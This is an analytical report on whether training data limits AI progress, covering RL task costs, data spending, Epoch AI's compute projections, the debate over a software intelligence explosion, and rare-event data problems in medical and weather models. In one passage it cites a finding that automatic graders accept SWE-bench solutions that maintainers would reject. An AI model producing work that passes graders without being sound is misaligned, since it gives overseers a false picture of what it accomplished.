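The compute figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that each attempt would take 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, with 64 attempts per training run and five runs using the same task:

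0.5 million tokens × $15 per million × 64 × 5 = $2,400

They concluded that developers should pay much more for good tasks, because a bad task also wastes compute. In a made-up example, 60% of $500 tasks are useful, compared with 80% of $1,000 tasks, and every task uses $2,400 of compute. Each useful task then costs $2,900 ÷ 0.6, or about $4,800, if developers buy the cheaper tasks, and $3,400 ÷ 0.8, or $4,250, if they buy the more expensive ones.

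This conclusion depends heavily on the cost of compute. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which may be far above the cost of running it. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for 2026, and typical attempts in 2025 took about 100,000. If an attempt cost $1 instead of $7.50, compute would be only $320 per task, or $3.2 million for all 10,000. Each useful task in the example would then cost about $1,370 with the cheaper tasks and $1,650 with the more expensive ones, so the cheaper tasks would be the better buy. Erdil and colleagues sell RL environments, so they benefit if developers accept their argument. A forecaster should treat $24 million as a high estimate unless the tasks are very long.

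### How much developers spend on data

In July 2026, DePue estimated that AI developers were paying data vendors about $7 billion a year, not counting work by their own staff, and projected that total data spending would pass $100 billion a year by 2030. The projection assumes that spending on data will grow along with spending on compute, and it implies that the market will roughly double every year. DePue also calls a more than tenfold increase quite reasonable, but ten times $7 billion is only $70 billion. Spending could grow more slowly if models come to need less data or can write good tasks themselves.

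Later figures mostly cover single companies or countries. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% from developers of foundation models. In June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and the company expected that to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year. Growth of 40% in six months would almost double revenue in a year, which is about the pace DePue's projection requires. But the forecast is Mercor's own, and one supplier can grow by taking business from others. In November, chief executive Brendan Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The funding shows that investors expect strong demand, but it doesn't measure current spending.

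Estimates for China are much lower. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies, according to a Forbes report that EconoTimes cites in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Huxiu puts China's core budget for advanced data at 1 to 2 billion yuan (about $150 million to $300 million). The Forbes figure covers a broader category of data work, which may explain part of the difference.

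Data is still a small expense compared with compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, $1 billion would be about 6% of a year's compute and infrastructure expenses, which probably include the cost of serving customers.

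A billion-dollar data budget is much larger relative to the cost of final training runs alone. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments and other research. Projections put the total at about $19 billion in 2026. If the share hasn't changed, OpenAI's final runs would cost about $1.9 billion, so the data budget would equal more than half that amount.

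### Why companies refuse to share their data

Companies may refuse to sell the records that would be most useful for training. A bank's files might show how it judges risky loans, for example, and a model trained on them could give the same skill to any competitor that uses the model. A commenter on DePue's essay argued that most large companies with valuable data will insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep the data they send. The commenter added that many publishers who licensed their text to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because the text has become more valuable.

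Customers may already be acting on such concerns. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter, along with stronger competition and the unpopularity of some other Claude models.

Leaks are another risk. Huxiu reports that Mercor lost 4 terabytes of data in a breach and faced a class-action lawsuit, and that Meta suspended its work with the company. Several of Meta's rivals also mostly stopped using Scale AI, once one of the largest data suppliers, after Meta invested in it. Kourabi and Patel say these rivals wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they most needed.

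One proposed remedy is exclusive fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a separate copy of a model on one customer's records and lets only that customer use it. OpenAI already offers a version of this, but in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel judged it unstable and too expensive for most customers. Startups were offering similar services for a fifth of the price, often at a loss, using open-weight models such as Qwen. Foody, whose company Mercor sells services to help with such training, says a growing number of companies now want to train their own models this way.

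Exclusive fine-tuning protects the data but also keeps it divided. If ten banks each train their own model, no model learns from the other nine banks' records. A type of fraud that each bank has recorded only twice would appear 20 times in their combined data.

The commenter's preferred remedy is for the model to keep learning during deployment, inside the customer's own systems, without passing what it learns back to the developer. This would give the model access to records that the customer would never sell. The model would have to learn from far fewer examples than current training methods require, since a single company may have only a few examples of an unusual task. If either remedy becomes common, models could improve considerably at particular companies without any change in the public model's benchmark scores.

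## Projecting AI progress when data is one of several limits

A training run needs electricity, chips and time as well as data, and the scarcest of them sets the maximum size of the run. A forecaster can therefore convert each input into the largest training run it would allow, measured in FLOP, and take the smallest:

largest possible run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

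Epoch AI used this method in 2024 to project the largest training runs of 2030. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, which would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI examined whether any input would run short first.

For power, they started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But the team expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs three times as long to spread out the demand:

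27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

US data centre capacity could grow from about 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts, slightly more than it would need.

The 6ND rule estimates training compute, in FLOP, as 6 times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so the largest training run the data can support uses 0.3 × D² FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that between 450 trillion and 23,000 trillion tokens would be available, counting images, video and repeated use of the same data.

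Latency limits how much training can be done in a given time. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum amount of time because signals must pass through every layer of the model and between chips. This limits the number of batches in a nine-month training run. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size they add little.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Middle of the range | Top ÷ bottom |
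|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^29 | 100 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^29 | 50 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^30 | 3,300 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^31 | 33 |

The middle column gives the geometric mean of each range. Its smallest entry, 2 × 10^29 for power, matches the team's overall result.

Taking the smallest of the middle values is somewhat optimistic, because all four inputs have to be sufficient at once. If the ranges are independent 80% intervals, symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that all four allow 2 × 10^29 FLOP is about one in three. The true chance is a little higher because the inputs are linked. For example, investors who pay for more chips will probably pay for more power too. A better method is to draw a random value from each range, take the smallest, and repeat thousands of times. Under the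 same assumptions, data allows less compute than power does in about a fifth of the draws, even though data's middle value is much higher.

### Why data had the widest range

The main reason is that compute, at 0.3 × D², grows with the square of the number of tokens, D. The highest estimate of available tokens was about 50 times the lowest, so the corresponding compute estimates differ by a factor of about 2,600.

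The token estimates also multiplied several uncertain guesses. To illustrate the high end, Epoch AI took 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each. It then assumed that the stock would double by 2030, that filtering would remove 80% of it, and that models would train on the rest for ten epochs:

(2,000 + 4,000) trillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24,000 trillion

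Counting ten epochs as ten times the data overstates the effective data. With a multiplier of 4, which is already optimistic for frontier pretraining, the total falls to 9,600 trillion tokens and the largest run falls to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, a sixth of the original estimate.

With text alone, data would have been a tighter limit than power. The team's central estimate of 500 trillion tokens of web text allows about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. They expected images, video and audio to roughly triple the available data, which would raise the limit ninefold to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. The conclusion that power would run short before data therefore depended on the assumption that models learn nearly as much from other media as from text, for which the team had little evidence.

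### Updating the projection

In *AI in 2030* (2025), Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 and suggested that developers could exhaust public text before 2027. Disclosed datasets are still far smaller than the total stock of public text.

The more important change was that RL weakened the link between compute and human data. DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, was trained with RL on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and it generated trillions of tokens of attempts at them. The 0.3 × D² formula assumes that all training compute goes to pretraining, so it overstates how much text is needed when some of the compute goes to RL. If half goes to RL, the text requirement falls by about 30%.

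Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Larger runs have probably happened since, but developers of closed models now disclose little. The table extrapolates from Grok 4 at three growth rates. The first target is the run that would use the full stock of public text, including repetition.

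| Growth in compute | 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 1 × 10^29 FLOP | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 4 times a year | Late 2028 | Spring 2029 | Late 2029 |
| 2.5 times a year | Mid-2030 | Spring 2031 | Early 2032 |

The slowest growth rate in the table is for the computing power of newly sold AI chips since 2024, which has slowed from about sixfold in 2023. The computing power used in individual training runs can grow faster than the total supply for a while, because developers can raise the share of the world's installed capacity that a run uses. The largest runs in 2025 used only about 2.5% of that capacity while they lasted.

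Frontier labs can't quadruple their compute every year indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply. If chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, buyers would have to multiply their spending by about 2.7 annually to keep supply quadrupling, and that spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

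Spending data from November 2026 suggest that the developers haven't reached this point. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. However, longer training runs may soon stop contributing. Epoch AI found that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and estimates that it will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027.

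A slowdown in compute would also postpone the data shortage. In the slowest row, developers don't need the full stock of text until 2030. Forecasters who predict shortages of both chips and text in 2028 are probably counting the same slowdown twice.

### The "peak data" warning of 2024

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, said that the field had reached "peak data" because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel and predicted that pretraining as developers knew it would end. He suggested that further progress might come from agents, synthetic data and using more compute while a model works on an answer.

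He was largely right about the new source of gains. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models three months earlier. These models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and RL lets them improve by practising on problems instead of reading more text. Epoch AI reports that the frontier score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

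The claim that pretraining was ending has less support. Disclosed datasets stopped growing in 2025, but a shortage of compute explains that at least as well. Larger pretraining runs also kept improving models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the first models known to have used more training compute than GPT-4, performed about as well on benchmarks as the earlier trend implied.

Benchmark results through November 2026 rule out the strongest version of the warning, that a shortage of text would have stopped progress by now. They can't show how much faster models would have improved with more text. Forethought believes that a shortage of high-quality internet data did slow progress in 2025, and that RL made up for it.

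Benchmarks are also a poor test of coverage. Most use tasks that a program can grade, and those are the tasks developers can most easily make data for. A model could score well with none of the data it needs to run a warehouse. Scores can mislead even in programming, where data is plentiful. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

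### DePue's case that data sets the pace

DePue thinks existing methods, with modest improvements and more compute, could automate most knowledge work if developers had the right data. On this view, models are better at software than at accounting or law because the web has much more relevant data for software. The speed of automation is therefore "directly rate-limited by our ability to collect data about it".

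Much of the missing data has never been written down, such as procedures, exceptions that experienced staff know how to handle, and judgement that people find hard to explain. DePue expects this data to become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by one percentage point may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it takes a system from doing 99% of a job to doing all of it.

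DePue accepts that researchers might find methods that need much less data, but considers such progress too slow and unpredictable to plan around. Even the most efficient method can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

### Forethought's case that data only slows progress

Forethought considers a different path, through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research well enough that each improvement speeds up the next, with little growth in compute. Its report examines whether data could run short before, during or after the explosion.

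AI has to match human AI researchers before the explosion, and Forethought largely agrees with DePue about this stage. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data showing how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may need to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of their work. The report says this could cause a significant delay.

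The explosion begins around the point when a company's AI systems alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Together, the AI systems and humans might supply ten times the research effort of the humans alone. If effort accounts for half of software progress and compute for the rest, progress becomes about three times faster (10^0.5). More data isn't essential at this stage, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

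Better data is harder to get. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or their work. To get data up to this ceiling, developers can filter text or pay for demonstrations. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Above the ceiling there is nobody to copy, so AI systems have to produce better examples than any they have seen, for instance by thinking for much longer. Producing these examples takes more compute, but it is possible because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

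AI systems have little training data about new research techniques, a problem the report calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. No such material exists for a technique that an AI system has just invented. The system could write a paper about it, but a model that learns inefficiently needs many varied examples, and producing them takes time and compute. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on its own inventions.

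Forethought's report argues that these problems slow every step without stopping the acceleration. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, and the second is still four times as fast as the first. The report considers it unlikely that data problems would more than double the length of the intelligence explosion.

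This acceleration depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. If the penalty grew with each step, the second step would speed up less. In the example, it would have to quadruple between steps to cancel the acceleration. But if each step would otherwise take 80% as long as the last, a 25% increase would be enough. Forethought gives a plausible reason for a constant penalty, which is that human data is equally unavailable at every step above the ceiling, but nobody has observed those steps. Some evidence suggests the penalty is small, since data in many fields is already close to the ceiling and software progress may not have slowed there.

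Compute could be a more serious limit than data. Some improvements in algorithms work only with larger training runs, and compute grows slowly during a software explosion. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent the acceleration. A forecast of the explosion should therefore account for whichever input is scarcest, not only for data.

After an intelligence explosion, AI would still lack data on most jobs. Forethought expects AI to learn them quickly because the explosion would have produced a learning algorithm at least as efficient as a human. In response to the usual objection that AI skills transfer poorly between fields, Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained models do. For example, AlphaZero's training method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

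Companies might still refuse to share their records. In the report's example, three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company can claim $4 of that because its data is now scarce. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out, even though all three could gain from a deal. Forethought is unsure how realistic this is, and guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

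### How long it takes to record a job

If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce 4,000 months of experience, or about 330 years. Forethought rounds this to 300. Whether that is enough depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Suppose a person needs three years of experience to do the job well:

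| Data AI needs, compared with a person | Experience to record | Time with 1,000 people recording |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 years | About a day |
| 100 times as much | 300 years | About 4 months |
| 1,000 times as much | 3,000 years | 3 years |
| 100,000 times as much | 300,000 years | 300 years |

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how sample-efficient AI will become. Forethought expects AI to be in the first row by the time it learns most jobs, while DePue plans on the assumption that it will keep needing far more data than people do.

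The current position is uncertain. Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), an essay by a podcaster who covers AI, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 100,000 to a million times as many. But this comparison includes learning language and general knowledge from scratch, which a pretrained model doesn't have to repeat for each job. Patel also says that developers use at least hundreds of experts for each new skill. If 300 experts each worked for a year, their 300 years of work would correspond to the second row.

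At that level, collecting the data would be expensive but feasible. If each expert costs $100,000 a year, 300 years of work costs $30 million. Covering 1,000 occupations would then cost $30 billion, less than a third of the yearly data spending that DePue projects for 2030. If ten times as much data were needed, the cost would rise to $300 billion. Both totals are rough, because a "skill" may be only a small part of an occupation and passive recordings may teach less than tasks that experts design and grade.

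Recording more people at work can't speed up the collection of every kind of data. If each worker meets a certain emergency once in 30 years, 300 years of recordings contain about ten examples. That might be enough for a human-level learner but is very little for a current model. For jobs that only one person does, Forethought says AI would have to shadow that person, as an apprentice would. Some results, such as whether a ten-year loan is repaid, take years to arrive no matter how many people are recorded.

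### Evidence on sample efficiency

The evidence so far supports DePue's view. Patel sees little clear progress in the sample efficiency of training and attributes most of the recent gains to more and better data. Reed makes a similar argument, and Forethought concedes that much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may come from better data. This matters because forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate from those measurements.

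Larger models alone won't close the gap. In the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can reach the same loss with a higher data penalty, which means with less data. Patel calculates that this would reduce the data requirement by a factor of only about ten. With the corrected constants, the factor is about seven. The formula is unreliable when data is scarce, but the best measured alternative, Kim and colleagues' ensembles, saved less data than that.

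Neither the senses nor evolution seems to explain why people learn from so much less data than AI models. Some researchers object that the comparison is unfair to AI because people also learn from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that counting all the senses brings a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap considerably. But people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory data. As for evolution, the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a trained model, though it could encode a very good learning algorithm.

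Forethought considers the human brain the best evidence that much better sample efficiency is possible. It also points to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. This already takes far less data than training, but it is less flexible than human learning and doesn't work over similarly long periods. Forethought expects that improving it enough would require models to build up internal representations that aren't in words, which is itself a research problem.

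The argument also requires AI systems that learn inefficiently to invent efficient learning, using research judgement that may itself depend on learning from little data. A reader of the report objected to this and suggested that an explosion may be impossible until AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency. Forethought answers that humans would keep doing the parts of research with the least data, while AI made up for its weaknesses through speed, numbers and constant checking. That could work, but the start of the explosion would depend on people for longer.

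DePue is right that some data doesn't exist, and Reed adds that some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, appears only after someone tries it. AI therefore can't learn every job inside a data centre, but learning outside one could still be fast, because an efficient learner might need only a few weeks of experience. Reed's stronger objection is that researchers can't tell whether a new learning algorithm works on real jobs without testing it on a wide range of them. Forethought thinks varied digital tasks and a few real ones would be enough for that test.

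Developers can automate common tasks even without better sample efficiency. A model may need thousands of times as much practice as a person, but the developer pays for that practice once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, as Patel points out. The dispute therefore matters most for rare tasks and for jobs that change faster than anyone can collect data on them.

A forecaster should assume by default that data requirements will stay at today's level, and assign a separate probability to a rapid fall. Training dataset size is a poor guide to which is happening, because developers use more data whenever they can. A better measure is how many new examples each generation of models needs to reach a fixed score in an unfamiliar line of work. A tenfold fall in that number would cut three years of recording to about four months.

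## Testing whether more data or compute would improve decision support

An AI system that advises on one decision can be short of data even when text is plentiful. A hospital that wants early warning of sepsis, for example, needs past patients whose outcomes it knows, and the public web has few of those. A forecaster can test whether more data or more compute would improve such a system in five steps:

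1. Count the independent past cases.
2. Check whether anyone recorded the outcomes.
3. Ask whether the result of the option not taken is ever observed.
4. Compare past conditions with those in which people will use the system.
5. Measure how the error changes as data and compute vary separately.

The first four steps need little or no model training, and they often settle the question.

### Counting events instead of records

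Suppose a hospital group has a million patient records and wants to predict a complication that affects one patient in 10,000. Only 100 records contain the event. If a model detects 80 of them, its measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08

The true rate is therefore probably between 72% and 88%, and more compute would not narrow that range. Halving the 8-point margin would take 400 events, or 4 million records. If the developer trains on half of the 100 events and tests on the other half, the margin grows to 11 points.

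A sample this small also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better. Suppose a larger model detects six events that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one detected. The detection rate rises from 80% to 84%. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

The 999,900 records without the event are useful for measuring false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1% of these patients, the hospital knows that rate to within 0.02 percentage points. The records are much less useful for learning what distinguishes the patients who have the complication. *Scalable Counterfactual Risk Estimation for Rare Events in Longitudinal Data* (Yin, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the statistical information is in the rare cases and that each additional non-case adds less. As a rule of thumb, the variance of a comparison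 between cases and non-cases is proportional to 1 + 1/J, where J is the number of non-cases per case. Going from one non-case per case to five reduces this factor from 2 to 1.2, while using all 9,999 reduces it only to 1.0001.

The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If they come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation within a group, the effective number is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

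If the 100 complications came from 20 outbreaks of five patients each, with a correlation of 0.5 between patients in the same outbreak, they would provide about as much information as 33 independent events, and the margin of error would be 14 points. Similarly, ten years of daily data that include only one financial crisis give a forecaster one crisis to learn from.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

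A large dataset can still record outcomes incorrectly. Epic, a US health-records software company, trains models on a database covering more than 300 million patients. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database consistently captures deaths in hospital but may miss deaths at home. If 10% of a group of patients die and a fifth of the deaths are missing, a model that fits the records perfectly will predict a death rate of 8%. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Linking the database to a death register would help much more.

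Developers sometimes use a substitute because the outcome they care about is hard to measure. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used health risk score that predicted spending as a stand-in for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them. The score therefore made them look healthier than they were and steered them away from programmes that would have helped them.

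In other cases the missing information is an input. *Generative AI for Social Impact* (Kong, Kim et al., 2025) describes a project that chose homeless young people in Los Angeles to spread advice on preventing HIV. The best choice depended on who knew whom, but the team could observe only a sample of those friendships.

### The option not taken

Records show only what happened after the decision someone made. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a doctor never sees how a treated patient would have done without treatment.

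Even accurate predictions can mislead for this reason. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a third, and doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients:

| Patients | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe cases | 900 | 180 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 1,000 mild cases | 100 | 2 (2%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |

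Overall, patients who took the drug died three times as often as those who didn't. A model without data on severity would correctly predict more deaths among treated patients, but a doctor who thought the drug caused the extra deaths would stop prescribing it.

Yin and colleagues set out three conditions for estimating a treatment's effect from records. The records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, including severity in this example. Every kind of patient must have had some chance of receiving each option. The recorded treatment must also match the one under consideration. If doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the second condition would fail, and a larger model couldn't fix that. The hospital would need an experiment, perhaps one that assigns the drug at random when doctors are undecided.

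The same problem arises when a hospital asks whether AI advice is helping. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers, in which using AI to screen 1,000 patients for cancer leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. The example assumes that 80% of the AI-related misses come to light, because a missed cancer usually prompts a review, compared with 1% of the AI-related finds. The hospital would then document eight cases of harm and, on average, 0.25 cases of benefit. It could avoid this bias by having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

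### Past conditions that no longer hold

A model that does well on old records can do badly in use. The usual measure in medicine is AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe an independent test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had passed internal tests, but in this one it scored 0.63, missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model.

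In another case, a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth scored only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries outside its development data. Refitting it to local records raised the score to 0.75.

A forecaster can check for this problem by training on earlier years and testing on later ones, or by training on some hospitals and testing on others. Passing the check is weaker evidence when people respond to the system. For example, Kong and colleagues have helped rangers plan patrols against poachers. Poachers change their behaviour as the patrols change, so last year's data can quickly become a poor guide.

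### Plotting error against data and compute

The last step is to train the same system many times. To plot the data curve, the developer holds compute fixed and trains on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the independent cases. For the compute curve, the developer uses all the data and varies model size, training time or the number of simulations per prediction. The developer needs to retune the settings at each point, because a badly tuned model can seem to need more data than it does. Error should be measured on the events that matter for the decision, since an average over all cases can hide errors on those events.

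| Error falls with more data | Error falls with more compute | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Collect more cases |
| No | Yes | Use a larger model or more simulations |
| Yes | Yes | Compare the cost of each improvement |
| No | No | Record something new, or accept the remaining error |

In the third row, suppose doubling the data costs $1 million and cuts the error by 2 percentage points, while doubling the compute costs $100,000 and cuts it by half a point. Compute is then the better buy at first, because it costs $200,000 per point and data costs $500,000. If the data curve is flat, more of the same data won't help, but adding a new measurement or a kind of case missing from the data still might.

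### Epic's medical models

The largest study of this kind in medicine is *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, by Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025). They turned the records of 118 million patients into sequences of tokens for diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and the passage of time, then trained models to predict the next token. To estimate a patient's risk of an event, a model simulates many possible futures and counts how many include it.

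The team trained models of ten sizes at four compute budgets. The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.520, and the best amount of data grew as compute to the power of 0.512. Both exponents are close to the square-root rule for text. The team then tested three larger runs on 78 tasks, and scores generally rose with each increase in scale.

Much of that improvement came from using more compute on the same patients' records. The training records held about 136 billion tokens. The middle model trained on 160 billion tokens, just over one pass through the records. The largest trained on 1.7 trillion, about 12 passes, and used 60 times as much compute.

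It helped less with first diagnoses of diseases such as dementia, each of which affected fewer than 1.5% of patients within two years. The largest model beat task-specific models on only one of six diseases by AUROC, but on all six by a measure better suited to rare events. More simulations per patient might help. The team ran 60, and if a patient's true risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of them contains the disease, in which case the model would report a risk of zero.

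Predictions of acute pancreatitis were hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis. The disease often begins suddenly, so the earlier records may contain no warning signs.

Nagarathnam and colleagues describe a successor from 2026, which used 2.2 times the training compute:

| Task in adults | Change from the earlier model |
|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | AUROC rose from 0.772 to 0.799 |
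| Length of hospital stay | Average error fell from 2.85 to 2.77 days |
| Six new diseases within two years | AUROC changed by between −1.7% and +1.9% |
| Results of four blood tests | Average error fell by 18% to 46% |

The new model also had better data. The old one sorted each test result into one of ten equally common ranges, so a mildly raised value and a dangerous one could share a token. The new one used 30 ranges, with finer divisions at the extremes, and added blood pressure, weight and more detail on medication. The team changed the data and the compute together, so they can't separate the effects. But the same increase in compute barely changed disease prediction, which suggests that the more detailed records explain much of the improvement on blood tests.

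The successor also shows that the effects of a training recipe can be mistaken for a data shortage. The 2025 study put the optimum at about 1,000 tokens per parameter. It fell to about 75 tokens per parameter after the team tuned the settings, shuffled the data better and changed how they represented the records.

Even this database, with 191 million usable patient records, is too small for some questions. The team didn't test disease prediction in children under two because the outcomes were too rare to measure reliably.

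### Smaller health datasets

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested models on seven health datasets, one of them synthetic, with between 303 and 99,492 records. Recording the same information in a different format barely changed the predictions. But AUROC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, and moving the cutoff for calling a patient high-risk changed up to 49.1% of the decisions. These problems persisted with other types of model, so the team attributes them to the data.

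Another dataset, a 2024 telephone survey with 44,888 usable records, did not include its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol that year. Moving the cutoff changed up to 64.2% of its decisions, the worst result of the seven. A health survey with 4,096 records but complete information had no clear failures. The comparison is limited because the two surveys measured different diseases and small samples often give inconclusive results. It still fits the general pattern that extra records don't make up for a missing measurement.

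### Forecasting the strongest cyclones

Weather researchers can test the effect of coverage by removing one kind of event from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained 25 versions of an AI weather model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. Some versions used all the data, some left out every period with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or above (a quarter of the samples), and others left out a random quarter but kept the strong storms. The team then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

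All three groups of models were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. The two groups trained on strong storms also forecast the Category 5 cyclones fairly well, even though one of them had trained on a quarter fewer samples. The third group, trained without strong storms, almost never predicted a Category 5. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. They had trained on as many samples as the reduced-data group that saw strong storms, so the absence of those storms explains the failure.

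Removing the strong storms from only one ocean did less harm, because the model could learn from similar storms elsewhere. A model trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still matched the full model on 3 of 13 cyclones there. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though their air pressure was just as low, because different physical processes drive them. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the same kind of learning between regions for Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall.

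Researchers disagree about how far this failure extends. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reported in 2026 that three AI models underestimated both how often local records were broken and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that the way those models were trained explains part of this. Each gives a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and there is an 80% chance of 38°C and a 20% chance of 43°C. A forecast of the average, 39°C, shows no record and is 4 degrees too low on days that reach 43°C. An ensemble, which simulates many possible outcomes, would show a 20% chance of a record.

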